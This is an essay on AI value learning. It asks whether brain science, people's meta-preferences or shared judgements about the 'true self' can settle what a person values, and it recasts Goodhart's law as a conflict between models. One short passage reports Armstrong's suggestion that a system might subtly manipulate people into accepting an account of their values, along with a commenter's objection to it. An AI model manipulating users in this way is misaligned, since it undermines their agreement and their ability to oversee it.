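Two models of a person can predict exactly the same behaviour even though only one describes what happens in the person's brain. For example, the default-bias and default-taste models predict the same lunch orders, but brain measurements might distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems don't rule out using knowledge of the brain to identify a person's values, because they concern only the person's policy, not the process that produces it. In an exchange with Steiner, one commenter argued on these grounds that such results show only how hard it is to infer values from outside. Facts about the brain and how it evolved might provide the information about values that is missing from behaviour.

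### Where motives come from

Byrnes has proposed a detailed account of human motivation. In *Two subsystems*, part of a series he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which carries out innate reactions. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem.

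Suppose somebody thinks of going to the gym. Perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors estimate what the thought will lead to, such as pain or a sweet taste. The Steering Subsystem combines these estimates with its own information, such as about hunger or injury, and produces a signal called *valence*, which marks the thought as good or bad overall. If valence is high, the thought persists and starts to direct the muscles. If it is low, the cortex drops the thought and produces another, perhaps of going to a café.

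In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives in the Steering Subsystem. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He points out that a game-playing program whose reward is always zero will act at random forever and never begin to pursue justice. He also cites the discovery of small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, just as others control aggression. Byrnes doesn't present his account as a consensus, and he expects most evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch.

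In Byrnes's account, when someone goes on hunger strike for freedom, the desire for food and the desire for freedom both come from innate drives. The desire for freedom gets more help from planning and willpower, which he attributes to social instincts like pride, since people who think about themselves tend to think about how they look to others. The addict's craving and wish to quit would also both come from innate drives. If he is right, we can't sort a person into agent and bias by supposing, as people often do, that the cortex holds considered values and older parts of the brain produce urges that interfere with them.

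Byrnes's account still leaves several candidates for what a person values, including the innate drives and the explicit desires that develop from them, and these can conflict. Byrnes imagines a person whose Steering Subsystem gives high valence to the thought of surgically altering that subsystem. The surgery may serve the person's values if those are their explicit desires, but it may replace them if they are the innate drives. A complete description of the circuits would be the same under either definition of the person's values.

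### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge's experiments with rats showed that wanting and liking depend on different mechanisms, though people usually assume that they want things because they like them. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews this work and applies it to addiction.

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge and colleagues tested this by watching the faces of rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. After the researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions, the rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. But they still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats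 pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no more signs of enjoying it.

In human studies too, suppressing dopamine lowers how much people say they want rewards, including drugs, but not how much they say they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, give normal ratings to milkshakes even when they show little interest in having one.

People can also want something in this way without being aware of it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

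Robinson and Berridge think that in vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system react more strongly to anything associated with the drug. Wanting therefore grows, while liking stays the same or even falls. The change in the dopamine system can last for months or years after the last dose.

Researchers dispute whether this applies to heroin. In one brain-imaging study, a dose of heroin produced euphoria in people addicted to it but no measurable release of dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the participants were taking methadone and were scanned only a day after their last methadone dose, when tolerance could have hidden the effect. They add that the method is insensitive, since the 8–9% change in signal that morphine produced in another study may reflect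 a roughly fivefold rise in dopamine. They accept that nobody has shown that heroin itself raises dopamine in humans, so the theory has weaker support for heroin than for cocaine.

According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), wanting normally works through the value of a reward, and it separates from liking mostly when drugs, disease or experimenters interfere with dopamine. If so, an observer could usually measure either wanting or liking and reach the same conclusion about what somebody wants, though addiction would be an exception.

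### Habits and goals

Neuroscientists also distinguish habits from actions aimed at a goal. In a typical experiment, they train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or pairing the food with illness. They give the rat the lever again but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new about the reward. A rat with moderate training now presses much less, whereas one with extensive training keeps pressing.

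*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains the difference by two ways of estimating an action's value. *Tree search* works through the action's consequences. Pressing the lever delivers food, but the food is no longer worth having, so pressing is no longer worthwhile. *Caching* stores a single number for each action, learned from past rewards. If pressing used to earn a reward of 1, its stored value stays near 1 after the food has lost its appeal.

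In this model, the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so the brain mostly uses it early in training. But each step of the search adds some error, so with enough practice the cached value becomes more reliable for actions further from the reward. Experiments with brain damage support this division. Rats without dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum still adjust to the value of the food after extensive training, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats keep pressing regardless of the food's value.

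This is the best case for using brain science to separate mistakes from values. Both methods estimate the same quantity, the reward an action will bring, and the cached estimate is out of date. An observer who knew that a rat was pressing because of an outdated estimate would have good reason not to conclude that it wanted the food.

However, experimenters can call the pressing a habit only if they know that the food has lost its value. As a precaution, the researchers in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) tested each mouse both after it had drunk the flavour it had been working for and after it had drunk a different one, so that fullness alone could not explain a difference between the two tests.

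The problem is harder with people. In a well-known experiment, people who had trained for three days to press a key for a snack kept pressing after they had eaten their fill of it, while those who had trained for one day pressed less. Three later studies failed to reproduce this difference. In two of them, most participants kept pressing even after one day of training, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits very quickly.

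Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment with 107 students, but used money instead of snacks and then turned one of the rewards into a loss. Two thirds clearly adjusted. The rest adjusted less and also rated the devalued reward higher, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. Longer training made students look less habitual. Of those who trained for three days, 12 out of 52 adjusted little, compared with 24 out of 55 who trained for one.

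Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies. Participants whose liking for the snack had fallen least tended to change their behaviour least. The correlations were modest, at 0.20 and 0.28, so they don't explain every case. But they suggest that researchers attributed some people's actions to habit when those people were pursuing something they wanted. The researchers had to assume what the participants wanted before they could identify the mechanism.

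Three experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used a different test and also found no sign of habits after three days of practice. Reaction times have given clearer results. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (Michiels, Man and colleagues, 2026) found that people were slower to abandon a heavily practised response than a less practised one. During training, the heavily practised responses produced more activity in the posterior putamen, an area that earlier studies had linked to habits. However, when the researchers fitted a model of the decision process to the choices and reaction times, several combinations of parameters fitted equally well.

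Whether an addict injects heroin out of habit or strong wanting affects what the injections show about the addict's values. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025) reports evidence of weaker goal-directed control in groups including people with alcohol and gambling disorders. Robinson and Berridge object to the habit explanation because people with addictions keep finding new ways to get money and drugs, which takes planning. If the addict injects out of habit, the injections are poor evidence of wanting heroin at all. If strong wanting drives them, an observer still has to decide whether that wanting is what the addict values.

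### A wiring diagram without labels

Armstrong argues that even if neuroscientists resolved these disputes and produced a complete diagram of the addict's brain, they would still need to decide which parts of it were preferences. He distinguishes *black-box* knowledge of an agent, which covers what it does in every situation, from *white-box* knowledge, which covers the algorithm inside. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector" to the components of that algorithm.

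In one of Armstrong's diagrams, two modules receive information and both feed a third. We can label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences" and the third "action selector", but swapping the first two labels doesn't change any of the arrows. We can also redraw the boundaries so that the beliefs and preferences modules only pass information along and the action selector contains everything else. That version is simpler because we don't have to specify where the real modules begin and end. It is close to the indifferent explanation of the bar customer, in which the planner ignores the rewards.

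We can also reverse the signs of the planner and the reward function when we describe a brain. Suppose a signal in a rat's brain rises whenever the rat is about to pursue food. Most people would label the signal "wanting". Someone could instead label it "aversion" and say that the circuit acting on it makes the rat pursue whatever it dislikes most. Both descriptions fit the same cells and connections.

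One commenter objected that dividing a system into modules usually makes it simpler to describe. For example, when hockey teams switch sides for the second period, what happens next is much easier to describe if you separate what the teams are trying to do from how they play. Armstrong replied that the division that gives the shortest description will probably not be the one that separates preferences from everything else, but accepted that this is worth testing.

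Armstrong thinks some labels are better than others. For instance, we expect preferences to change more slowly than beliefs, and we take a red face and shouting as signs of anger. Each such assumption rules out many labellings, and in Armstrong's optimistic scenario a few assumptions would be enough to isolate a person's preferences. But these assumptions come from what people already think preferences are like, and no amount of observation would add them to the diagram.

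Even the assumption about speed takes some judgement to apply. The addict's sensitivity to drug cues looks like a preference because it can last for years, but the cravings it causes come in short bursts and so don't look like one.

### Which signal is the addict's value?

Brain scans of the addict might show strong wanting for heroin and almost no liking, while the addict sincerely intends to quit. An assistant could treat the wanting, the liking or the intention as what the addict values.

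| What counts as the value | How the other two appear | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting | Liking is beside the point, and the intention to quit is an obstacle | Helps the addict get heroin |
| Liking | Wanting is a bad guide to enjoyment, and the intention to quit is a better one | Looks for something the addict enjoys more |
| The intention to quit | Wanting is interference, and liking is beside the point | Keeps heroin out of reach |

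Treating wanting as a value leads to something like the pressure model, and treating the intention to quit as a value leads to the override model. Treating liking as a value also makes taking heroin a mistake, but only as long as the addict doesn't enjoy it.

Measurements of addiction show only that wanting is high compared with liking. Robinson and Berridge describe this wanting as excessive, and most people would agree, but calling it excessive on that basis treats liking as the standard. People don't apply this standard consistently. Hardly anyone would call it a malfunction if a novelist wanted to finish a book far more than they enjoyed writing it. But if a Parkinson's patient enjoyed milkshakes and never asked for one, most people would go by the patient's enjoyment and offer one.

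Neuroscientists can provide good evidence that a drug caused an addict's wanting, but a chemical cause doesn't by itself make a desire a mistake. Someone who believes in true values would therefore need another reason to discount the wanting. Some patients who take drugs that act on dopamine for Parkinson's disease develop behaviour that resembles addiction. Another patient might regain an interest in music. Most people would discount the compulsion and respect the interest, even though the treatment caused both.

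### Does evolution supply the labels?

Evolution might seem to provide a more neutral standard. The brain's reward system presumably evolved because it led animals to pursue food, mates and other things that helped them reproduce. Heroin activates the system without providing any of these, so one could call the addict's craving a malfunction.

The commenter who raised evolution with Steiner thought that we can learn a lot from it about what humans probably want. Steiner agreed, but only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want. Evolution can help show how well an interpretation of one creature fits others, but somebody still has to make the first interpretation. For example, if we argue that humans want sweet food because other apes do, we have already decided that the apes want sweetness rather than calories or surviving offspring, though their evolutionary history is compatible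 with all three.

People also reject the evolutionary standard when they dislike its results. The drives behind parental care presumably evolved because they helped parents spread their own genes. The reasoning that makes the craving a malfunction would also make love for an adopted child a malfunction.

### How many explanations survive?

A wiring diagram alone excludes few explanations, because Armstrong's relabellings and the reversed signs are compatible with any diagram. It excludes far more when we add assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute. If preferences tend to bring about the things they are preferences for, the bar customer isn't anti-greedy. If a preference must also correspond to something in the brain that helps produce behaviour, we can discard the indifferent explanation, and the greedy one too unless the brain contains a reward for everything the customer does.

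Brain data could also settle some narrower disputes. For example, it might show that someone who keeps the ticked lunch gets no pleasure from doing so. That would count against the default-taste model if the supposed taste is for the pleasure of not deciding.

Knowledge of the brain rules out most of the explanations that a person's behaviour allows, but those that remain include the ones people argue about. Two observers can agree on every measurement of an addict's wanting, liking and intention to quit, and still disagree about how much each should count. More precise measurements would not resolve that disagreement.

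They would have less to disagree about if the same thing drove a person's choices, gave the person pleasure and had the person's approval. That is probably common outside addiction. When somebody wants lunch, enjoys it and sees no reason to skip it, an assistant can bring lunch without deciding whether the value is the wanting, the enjoyment or the approval.

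## Can people's own views about how to be modelled settle the matter?

When wanting, enjoyment and approval diverge, as they do in the addict, an observer could ask the addict which should count. Steiner and Armstrong both favour something like this. They hold that a good model of a person is one the person endorses, or would endorse if the question came up.

A *meta-preference* is a preference about how to infer, weigh or reconcile one's own preferences. The addict has one if, when calm, they want an assistant to ignore whatever they ask for during a craving. Steiner has one against overly literal models. In a comment under Armstrong's *A theory of human values* (2019), Steiner warns that a system using its most accurate picture of the world might conclude that "Charlie wants to emit CO2", presumably because Steiner reliably does so by breathing. Such a model could make excellent predictions,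 but hardly anyone would accept it as an account of what they want.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made an older version of this idea famous in 1971. He called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. For example, an unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, while a willing addict is glad to act on it. Frankfurt thought that the unwilling addict identifies with the wish to abstain, so the craving moves them against their will. This supports the override model for the unwilling addict but not for the willing one.

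Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it is unclear why it should have authority over the others. An observer can use Frankfurt's distinction to know what to look for, but giving the second-order desire the final say is still a normative assumption.

It can also be hard to tell whether somebody has a second-order desire. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* (2020), Steiner suggests that saying a smoker wants to quit could mean that they would accept a pill that stops them smoking, that they have certain feelings and ways of talking, or that, if they were helping to train a powerful AI system, they would change its code so that it didn't count smoking among their real preferences. Steiner thinks these have no common essence and just form a pattern that we use to predict and talk about people. A smoker who talks about quitting every day might refuse the pill,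 and then whether they want to quit depends on which meaning the observer adopts.

### Armstrong's plan for combining preferences

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda aims to turn one person's preferences at a given time into a utility function. It starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons that people make in their own mental models of the world, between situations that differ in one respect. For example, someone might not want to walk down an alley because of the risk of a mugging. Armstrong accepts that treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption, and writes that "the universe does not compel us" to make it.

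People have never thought about most situations, so the system also estimates how they would answer short hypothetical questions. They have to be short because a long, persuasive question might create a preference instead of revealing it. The system weights each partial preference by its strength, groups similar ones, extends them to new situations and, in the simplest version, adds them up.

Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences, but they don't automatically override them. Someone's vague wish to live up to a formal standard needn't override their love for a particular person. *Toy model #6* applies the same rule to reasoning, so a person's rational preferences dominate the others only if that person puts great weight on being rational.

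Many meta-preferences also come with conditions. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the example of wanting to believe a philosophical position if given a very convincing argument for it. A system that took this literally could lead a person to almost any philosophical position, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing.

Preferences can also oppose one another in a circle. Armstrong proposes a method for handling this in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). No preference may endorse itself. The method puts the preferences in some order and adjusts the weight of each by the endorsements of those before it, without letting any weight fall below zero. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the resulting weights.

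Suppose the addict's desire for heroin has a weight of 6 and the wish to quit a weight of 4, and each opposes the other with full force. If the wish to quit comes first, it keeps its weight of 4 and reduces the desire for heroin to 2. If the desire for heroin comes first, it keeps its weight of 6 and reduces the wish to quit to 0. The averages over the two orders are 4 for heroin and 2 for quitting.

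But if a craving is just a desire for heroin, with no opinion about quitting, then only the wish to quit opposes the other desire. The desire for heroin still averages 4, but the wish to quit stays at 4 in both orders. Whether the desire for heroin outweighs or only ties with the wish to quit therefore depends on whether a craving includes a judgement about that wish. Armstrong's procedure can't determine this, because it takes the answer as an input.

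### Two models that confirm themselves

The same difficulty arises for any system that tries to model people the way they want to be modelled. To find out what a user wants, the system has to interpret what the user says and does, which requires a model of how the user's words and actions relate to their wants. It hasn't yet identified the model the user prefers, so it has to use the one it started with. It can then switch to whichever model the user seems to prefer, interpret the evidence again, and repeat this until the model stops changing.

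Suppose a user watches videos every evening but says they would rather read novels. They add, "Go by what I say, not by what I do." They also write reading lists and ignore them.

One system starts with a testimony model, which takes people at their word. It treats the evenings of video as lapses. The user's request to go by what they say is itself testimony, so the system accepts it as a sincere meta-preference and becomes more confident in the model.

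Another system starts with a rationalisation model, which treats such statements as attempts to look good. It concludes that the user prefers videos. It discounts the request as another attempt to look good and treats the ignored reading lists as evidence that even the user doesn't take these statements seriously, so it becomes more confident in the rationalisation model.

We can put numbers on this. Let w be the share of weight that a system gives to the user's statements, with the rest going to their actions. The system uses the same shares to decide what w should be. If the statements ask for a share of a, and the actions suggest a share of b, the next value is

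w′ = wa + (1 − w)b.

In the example, the user asks for 100% but their actions suggest 0%, so w′ = w and the system stays wherever it began. The table compares this with a user whose statements and actions are less extreme.

| Statements ask for | Actions suggest | Starting share | After one round | After two | After three | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
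| 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 30% | 90% | 75% | 68% | 64% | 60% |
| 80% | 30% | 10% | 35% | 48% | 54% | 60% |

The less extreme user might say, "Trust me, except when I'm showing off," and might sometimes follow a reading list. Both systems then end at 60%, wherever they started. So the circularity doesn't always make the result depend on the starting model. In this example, it does so when trusting either kind of evidence means giving the other no weight.

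A system could also make matters worse by favouring whichever source already has more weight. If it weights each source by the square of that source's current share, then for the first user a starting share of 60% rises to 96% in three rounds, while a starting share of 40% falls to 4%.

Asking a person more questions may not help. In the discussion under Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* (2019), a commenter suggested that a system could look for cases where reasonable interpretations of a person conflict, then ask the person about them. This is a sensible way to choose between interpretations on which the person's answers are reliable. But under the rationalisation model, each answer is another attempt to look good. Steiner also doubted that people can reliably tell an AI system what they value, partly because they say foolish things about remote situations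 to protect their self-image.

### Is the circle acceptable?

Steiner replies that value learning has to start somewhere. Even deciding to learn the values of humans rather than those of evolution is a choice of the same kind as a meta-preference. Steiner therefore accepts the self-reference and thinks we may want a system to reason about us in a particular way without having a deep justification for it. Armstrong takes a similar view of his own agenda, which he compares to giving an AI system four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, then letting it finish designing the racing car.

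Steiner is right that some starting point is unavoidable, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour and simplicity can't supply one. The example of the less extreme user also shows that an arbitrary starting point needn't produce an arbitrary result. Steiner has suggested treating higher levels of meta-preference as corrections that quickly become small, and the last two rows of the table fit that pattern. But somebody had to decide that the user's actions suggest a share of 30%, and a more suspicious observer could infer 0% from the same half-finished reading lists.

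A process can also settle in a bad place. Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015) discusses people who revise their moral views until they no longer want to change anything. At that point, he writes, "the morality judges itself". Someone trying to reconcile the preservation of cultures with individual freedom could reach consistency by dropping one of them. The dropped value is then unlikely to return, because nothing in the remaining views gives a reason to restore it. Armstrong thinks there are many such stopping points, and that errors early in the process can greatly change where it ends.

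His remedy in *Values determined by “stopping” properties* (2018) is to penalise a process for moving too far from where it began. In the comments, he suggests measuring the distance from one utility function U to another, V, by how much U loses when somebody maximises V instead:

d(U, V) = (U's score when someone maximises U) − (U's score when someone maximises V).

We can try this on the addict, using the reward functions that give 1 or 0 for each situation, craving or calm. Maximising the override model's rewards scores 2 on that model. Maximising the pressure model's rewards means supplying heroin in both situations, which scores 0 on the override model. The distance from the override model to the pressure model is therefore 2, and the distance in the other direction is also 2. The penalty discourages a system that starts with either model from moving to the other, so it protects the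 addict's original values only if the system had them right at the start.

However, some dependence on the starting point is desirable. Steiner pictures people changing themselves as water running downhill. The water may stop in a nearby lake, where the person is still human but has some updated preferences and is perhaps a little more consistent. Or it may reach the ocean, where many different people would end up and nothing of the person's origin remains. A good process should lead different people to different lakes. The user with the reading lists has a different problem, because the same person ends up in two places depending on who built the system.

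People's meta-preferences may also be bad. A commenter under "A theory of human values" objected that many people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences". Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. Steiner has similarly complained that it would often be disastrous for a system to act on what people say about how to combine their preferences. Both responses are sensible, but they require a standard for recognising a bad meta-preference. If designers supply that standard, the person's endorsement no longer determines which model is right.

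Endorsement is also easy to corrupt. Armstrong notes that many people would reject any account of their values simply because a machine had produced it. He suggests that if we were confident the account was safe, we might want the system to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter replied that people who found out about the manipulation would trust the system less. A person's agreement is also poor evidence for a model if the system caused them to agree.

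Steiner's reply therefore justifies using a starting model without first proving it correct, but it doesn't show that meta-preferences will lead different starting models to the same result. Steiner's view doesn't require the results to agree, since it allows several acceptable models of the same person. But anyone hoping that meta-preferences will restore a single right answer needs another argument.

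### Do people already share a starting model?

A better argument may come from Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that people must share normative assumptions if they often agree about who is being irrational. Their theorems apply to human observers as well as to machines, so people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Designers could start from these shared assumptions instead of inventing their own.

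The inference is good in cases where people agree. Nearly everyone would say that a visitor to Britain who looks the wrong way before stepping into the road has made a mistake. But Armstrong and Mindermann don't estimate how often people agree, and the studies they cite elsewhere in the paper are about disagreement.

In one of these studies, Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour and found systematic differences. She attributed these to different cultural conceptions of the person, not to differences in information or experience. If she is right, giving both groups the same facts might not make them agree. Such differences could also affect which model people choose. An observer who attributes a relapse to the addict's character may treat the injection as an expression of what the addict wants, while one who attributes it to a quarrel at home may treat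 it as a distortion of what the addict wants.

People from the same culture also disagree. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked participants which choices in the Allais gambles were rational, and got different answers. Some participants changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers.

Even one person's judgements can be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they are partly blind to their own biases. A system that asks users which model they endorse might therefore get a different answer if it asked its questions in a different order.

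These findings are compatible with a lot of agreement. Two people can agree about visitors who look the wrong way and about most everyday mistakes but disagree about the Allais gambles. Unfortunately, a system most needs guidance in the disputed cases.

### The true self

Psychologists have studied a judgement much like the choice between models of the addict. When someone is torn between staying sober and using drugs, people tend to think one of these desires is more authentic. They talk as if everyone has a "true self" to which some desires belong more than others.

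In a typical experiment, participants read about a person whose behaviour changes from bad to good or from good to bad, and judge whether the change reveals the person's true self. In the first of three such studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), observers were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second study found the same effect and showed that observers' own moral values influenced what they took another person's true self to be.

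A man might be attracted to men but believe on religious grounds that homosexuality is a sin. These results suggest that an observer who shares his belief will tend to identify his true self with that belief, while one who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality will tend to identify it with the attraction, even if both observers know the same facts about him.

Other researchers have asked which changes would make someone a fundamentally different person. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people consider moral traits more essential to someone's identity than memory, personality or preferences. Kevin Tobia found that people consider morally good traits more essential than bad ones.

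The same tendency affects judgements that any model of a person includes. Earlier studies had found that people's beliefs about what someone values, and about whether someone has shown weakness of will, depend on whether they approve of the behaviour. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, ran five experiments using the same materials and traced these differences to beliefs about the true self. Anyone who says that the addict injects heroin out of weakness of will has more or less adopted the override model. Someone who disapproves of heroin will probably find that model more natural than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about everything the addict does.

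Lewis recommended interpreting people as desiring what they ought to desire. These experiments suggest that many people already do something similar. They seem to assume that everyone is good deep down, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann predicted. But people who share this assumption can still choose different models, because they disagree about what is good. Someone who believes in objective moral facts could answer that the observers with the correct morality see the true self accurately. That would restore a single answer, but we would have to settle what is good first.

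The experiments are limited evidence about modelling. They concern judgements of other people, and a person may see their own true self differently. Participants who say that a desire isn't part of someone's true self may still accept that the person has the desire.

### What agreement provides, and for whom

When people share assumptions, judgements about values can be objective in roughly the way that judgements about grammar are. Whether an English sentence is grammatical depends entirely on English speakers, but an individual speaker can still get the grammar wrong, and a learner can discover the rules. Similarly, if an addict, their friends and their doctor all assume that wishes during a craving don't count, an assistant that treats those wishes as the addict's values is mistaken by standards they all accept.

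This objectivity holds for people who share the assumptions. It gives an outsider no reason to accept them, just as the rules of English give a French speaker no reason to change how they speak. It also depends on which judgements the designers collect. A system trained on the judgements of people who disapprove of heroin would probably learn that the addict's true self wants to quit, but it might learn something else from other people's judgements.

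Relying on shared judgement about how to model people is hardest to defend when the person being modelled doesn't share it. One of Frankfurt's willing addicts, for example, wants heroin and approves of wanting it, but might have friends who are sure that the addict's real self wants to stop. A system that relies on shared judgement will use the friends' model, while one that relies on the addict's own meta-preferences will use the addict's. The friends may be right about the harm heroin does, but their agreement with one another doesn't give the addict a reason to accept their model.

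## What becomes of Goodhart's law if there are no true values?

An AI system has to act on some model of its user, even if other acceptable models conflict with it. Goodhart's law seems to show why that is dangerous, since it describes what happens when somebody pursues an imperfect target too hard. But people usually state the law by comparing the target with what is truly valuable. Steiner thinks there are no true values, and therefore restates the law as a conflict between models.

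### A proxy and a true value

Goodhart's law began as a remark about economic policy. Charles Goodhart's original version, from 1975, was that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

AI researchers usually state Goodhart's law in terms of a true value, V, and a proxy, U, which has gone up and down with V in the past. When somebody maximises U, the two tend to stop moving together.

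For the dolphin trainers, V was the cleanliness of the pool and U was the number of pieces of rubbish the dolphins handed over. Suppose twenty plastic bags blow into the pool. If the dolphins hand over each bag whole, they earn twenty fish and the pool is clean. If they tear each bag into five, they can earn a hundred fish from the same rubbish, and they can hide some of the pieces underwater to hand over on days when no bags blow in. U is then five times as high, but the pool stays dirty for longer.

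### Four ways the link can break

Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and he and David Manheim later stated them more formally. Basketball gives an example of each. Suppose a coach wants skilled players (V) but picks them by height (U).

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the true value plus noise, U = V + X. Options with a high U tend to have a high X as well as a high V. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same spread, options with U = 4 have an average V of 2. Height, for example, is a proxy for basketball ability. A seven-foot stranger is probably quite good at basketball but not the best, and a 6'3" player has won the NBA's most valuable player award. Picking the option with the highest U is still the best bet in regressional Goodhart, although its V will usually be lower than its U. Manheim and Garrabrant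 say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

In *extremal* Goodhart, very high values of U occur only in unusual situations, where the usual relationship between U and V no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8'11" and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example, in which U and V usually rise together but U² + V² can't exceed a fixed limit. If the limit is 100 and V is usually about nine tenths of U, then raising U to 7 brings V to about 6.3. But V can be at most about 4.4 when U is 9, and it must be 0 when U is 10.

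In *causal* Goodhart, somebody raises U in a way that doesn't affect V. A coach who noticed that tall players do well might mistake the correlation for a cause and give the team high-heeled shoes. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk on the metrics that developers use to train and test AI systems, makes the general point that a correlation between a metric and its target doesn't show whether raising the metric will keep improving the target.

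In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. One college player told the team's publicist that he wanted to be seven feet tall, and the records listed him at that height from then on. The dolphins are another example. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures of this kind cobra effects, after a possibly legendary episode in colonial India, when the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

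### Why the usual form makes value learning look hopeless

All four mechanisms are described in terms of V, and formal work on the law usually includes it too. For example, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats a reward function as a proxy for a "true objective" and studies how optimising the proxy beyond a critical point worsens performance on that objective.

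If people have true values V, whatever an AI system learns about those values is another proxy U. It may be a far better proxy than a count of rubbish, but it will differ from V somewhere, and a powerful optimiser may push the world towards states where the two differ.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which people value several features of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy leaves out at least one of those features. As the optimiser approaches the highest possible value of the proxy, every omitted feature falls to its minimum, because any resources spent on it could have raised the proxy instead.

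In Neth's example, true value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Happiness is easier to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The table shows one possible path for the optimiser.

| | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Using up the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Trading beauty for happiness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
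| End | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, while true value rises at first and then falls well below where it started. But if happiness and beauty both start at 2, true value ends slightly higher than it began, at 4.25 instead of 4, so maximising a proxy is not always worse than doing nothing.

Steiner objects that the usual form leaves a designer with nothing to do. The designer can't check a learned proxy against V, because nobody can write V down, and any proxy short of V is open to the same argument. This makes V a tiny target that value learning will almost certainly miss. Steiner calls this way of thinking *Absolute Goodhart*.

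### Comparing models with other models

Steiner's alternative is *Relative Goodhart*, which replaces the proxy with one model of a person's values and replaces V with "other models, especially those we find obvious when doing verbal reasoning". The law then describes how optimising one model makes it diverge from the others.

We can apply this replacement to each of Garrabrant's mechanisms. Suppose a video site has two models of what a user values. The watching model is based on how long the user watches each video, and the ratings model is based on the stars the user gives afterwards. The site uses the watching model to choose videos.

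| Mechanism | How the models come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The option that scores highest on one model owes part of its score to that model's quirks | The video with the highest watching score has a less impressive ratings score |
| Extremal | One model's highest scores are in situations unlike those where the models agreed | The user watches for fifteen hours a day and gives every video one star |
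| Causal | An action raises one model's score in a way that doesn't affect the others | The site hides the stop button |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the model in use | Uploaders delay the ending of every story |

The arithmetic of the regressional case still works without a true value. Suppose each model's score is the sum of a part shared by both models and a part specific to that model, and all these parts are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same spread. A video that scores 4 on the watching model then scores 2 on average on the ratings model. The same is true in the other direction, so each model is an imperfect proxy for the other.

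Steiner adds a related problem that arises when one model is more detailed than another. A person might like the taste of sugar in a model made of brief sensations, and like dancing in a model that divides the day into activities. A pill that made water taste sweet would score highly in the sensation model but change nothing in the activity model.

### A hundred hours of free time

Suppose somebody has always had between 10 and 40 hours of free time a week, and has always been glad of more. Two models fit this history. In the steady model, h hours of free time are worth h. The peak model gives the same values up to 40 hours, but after that h hours are worth 80 − h, perhaps because the person would get bored or lonely.

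| Free hours a week | Steady model | Peak model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
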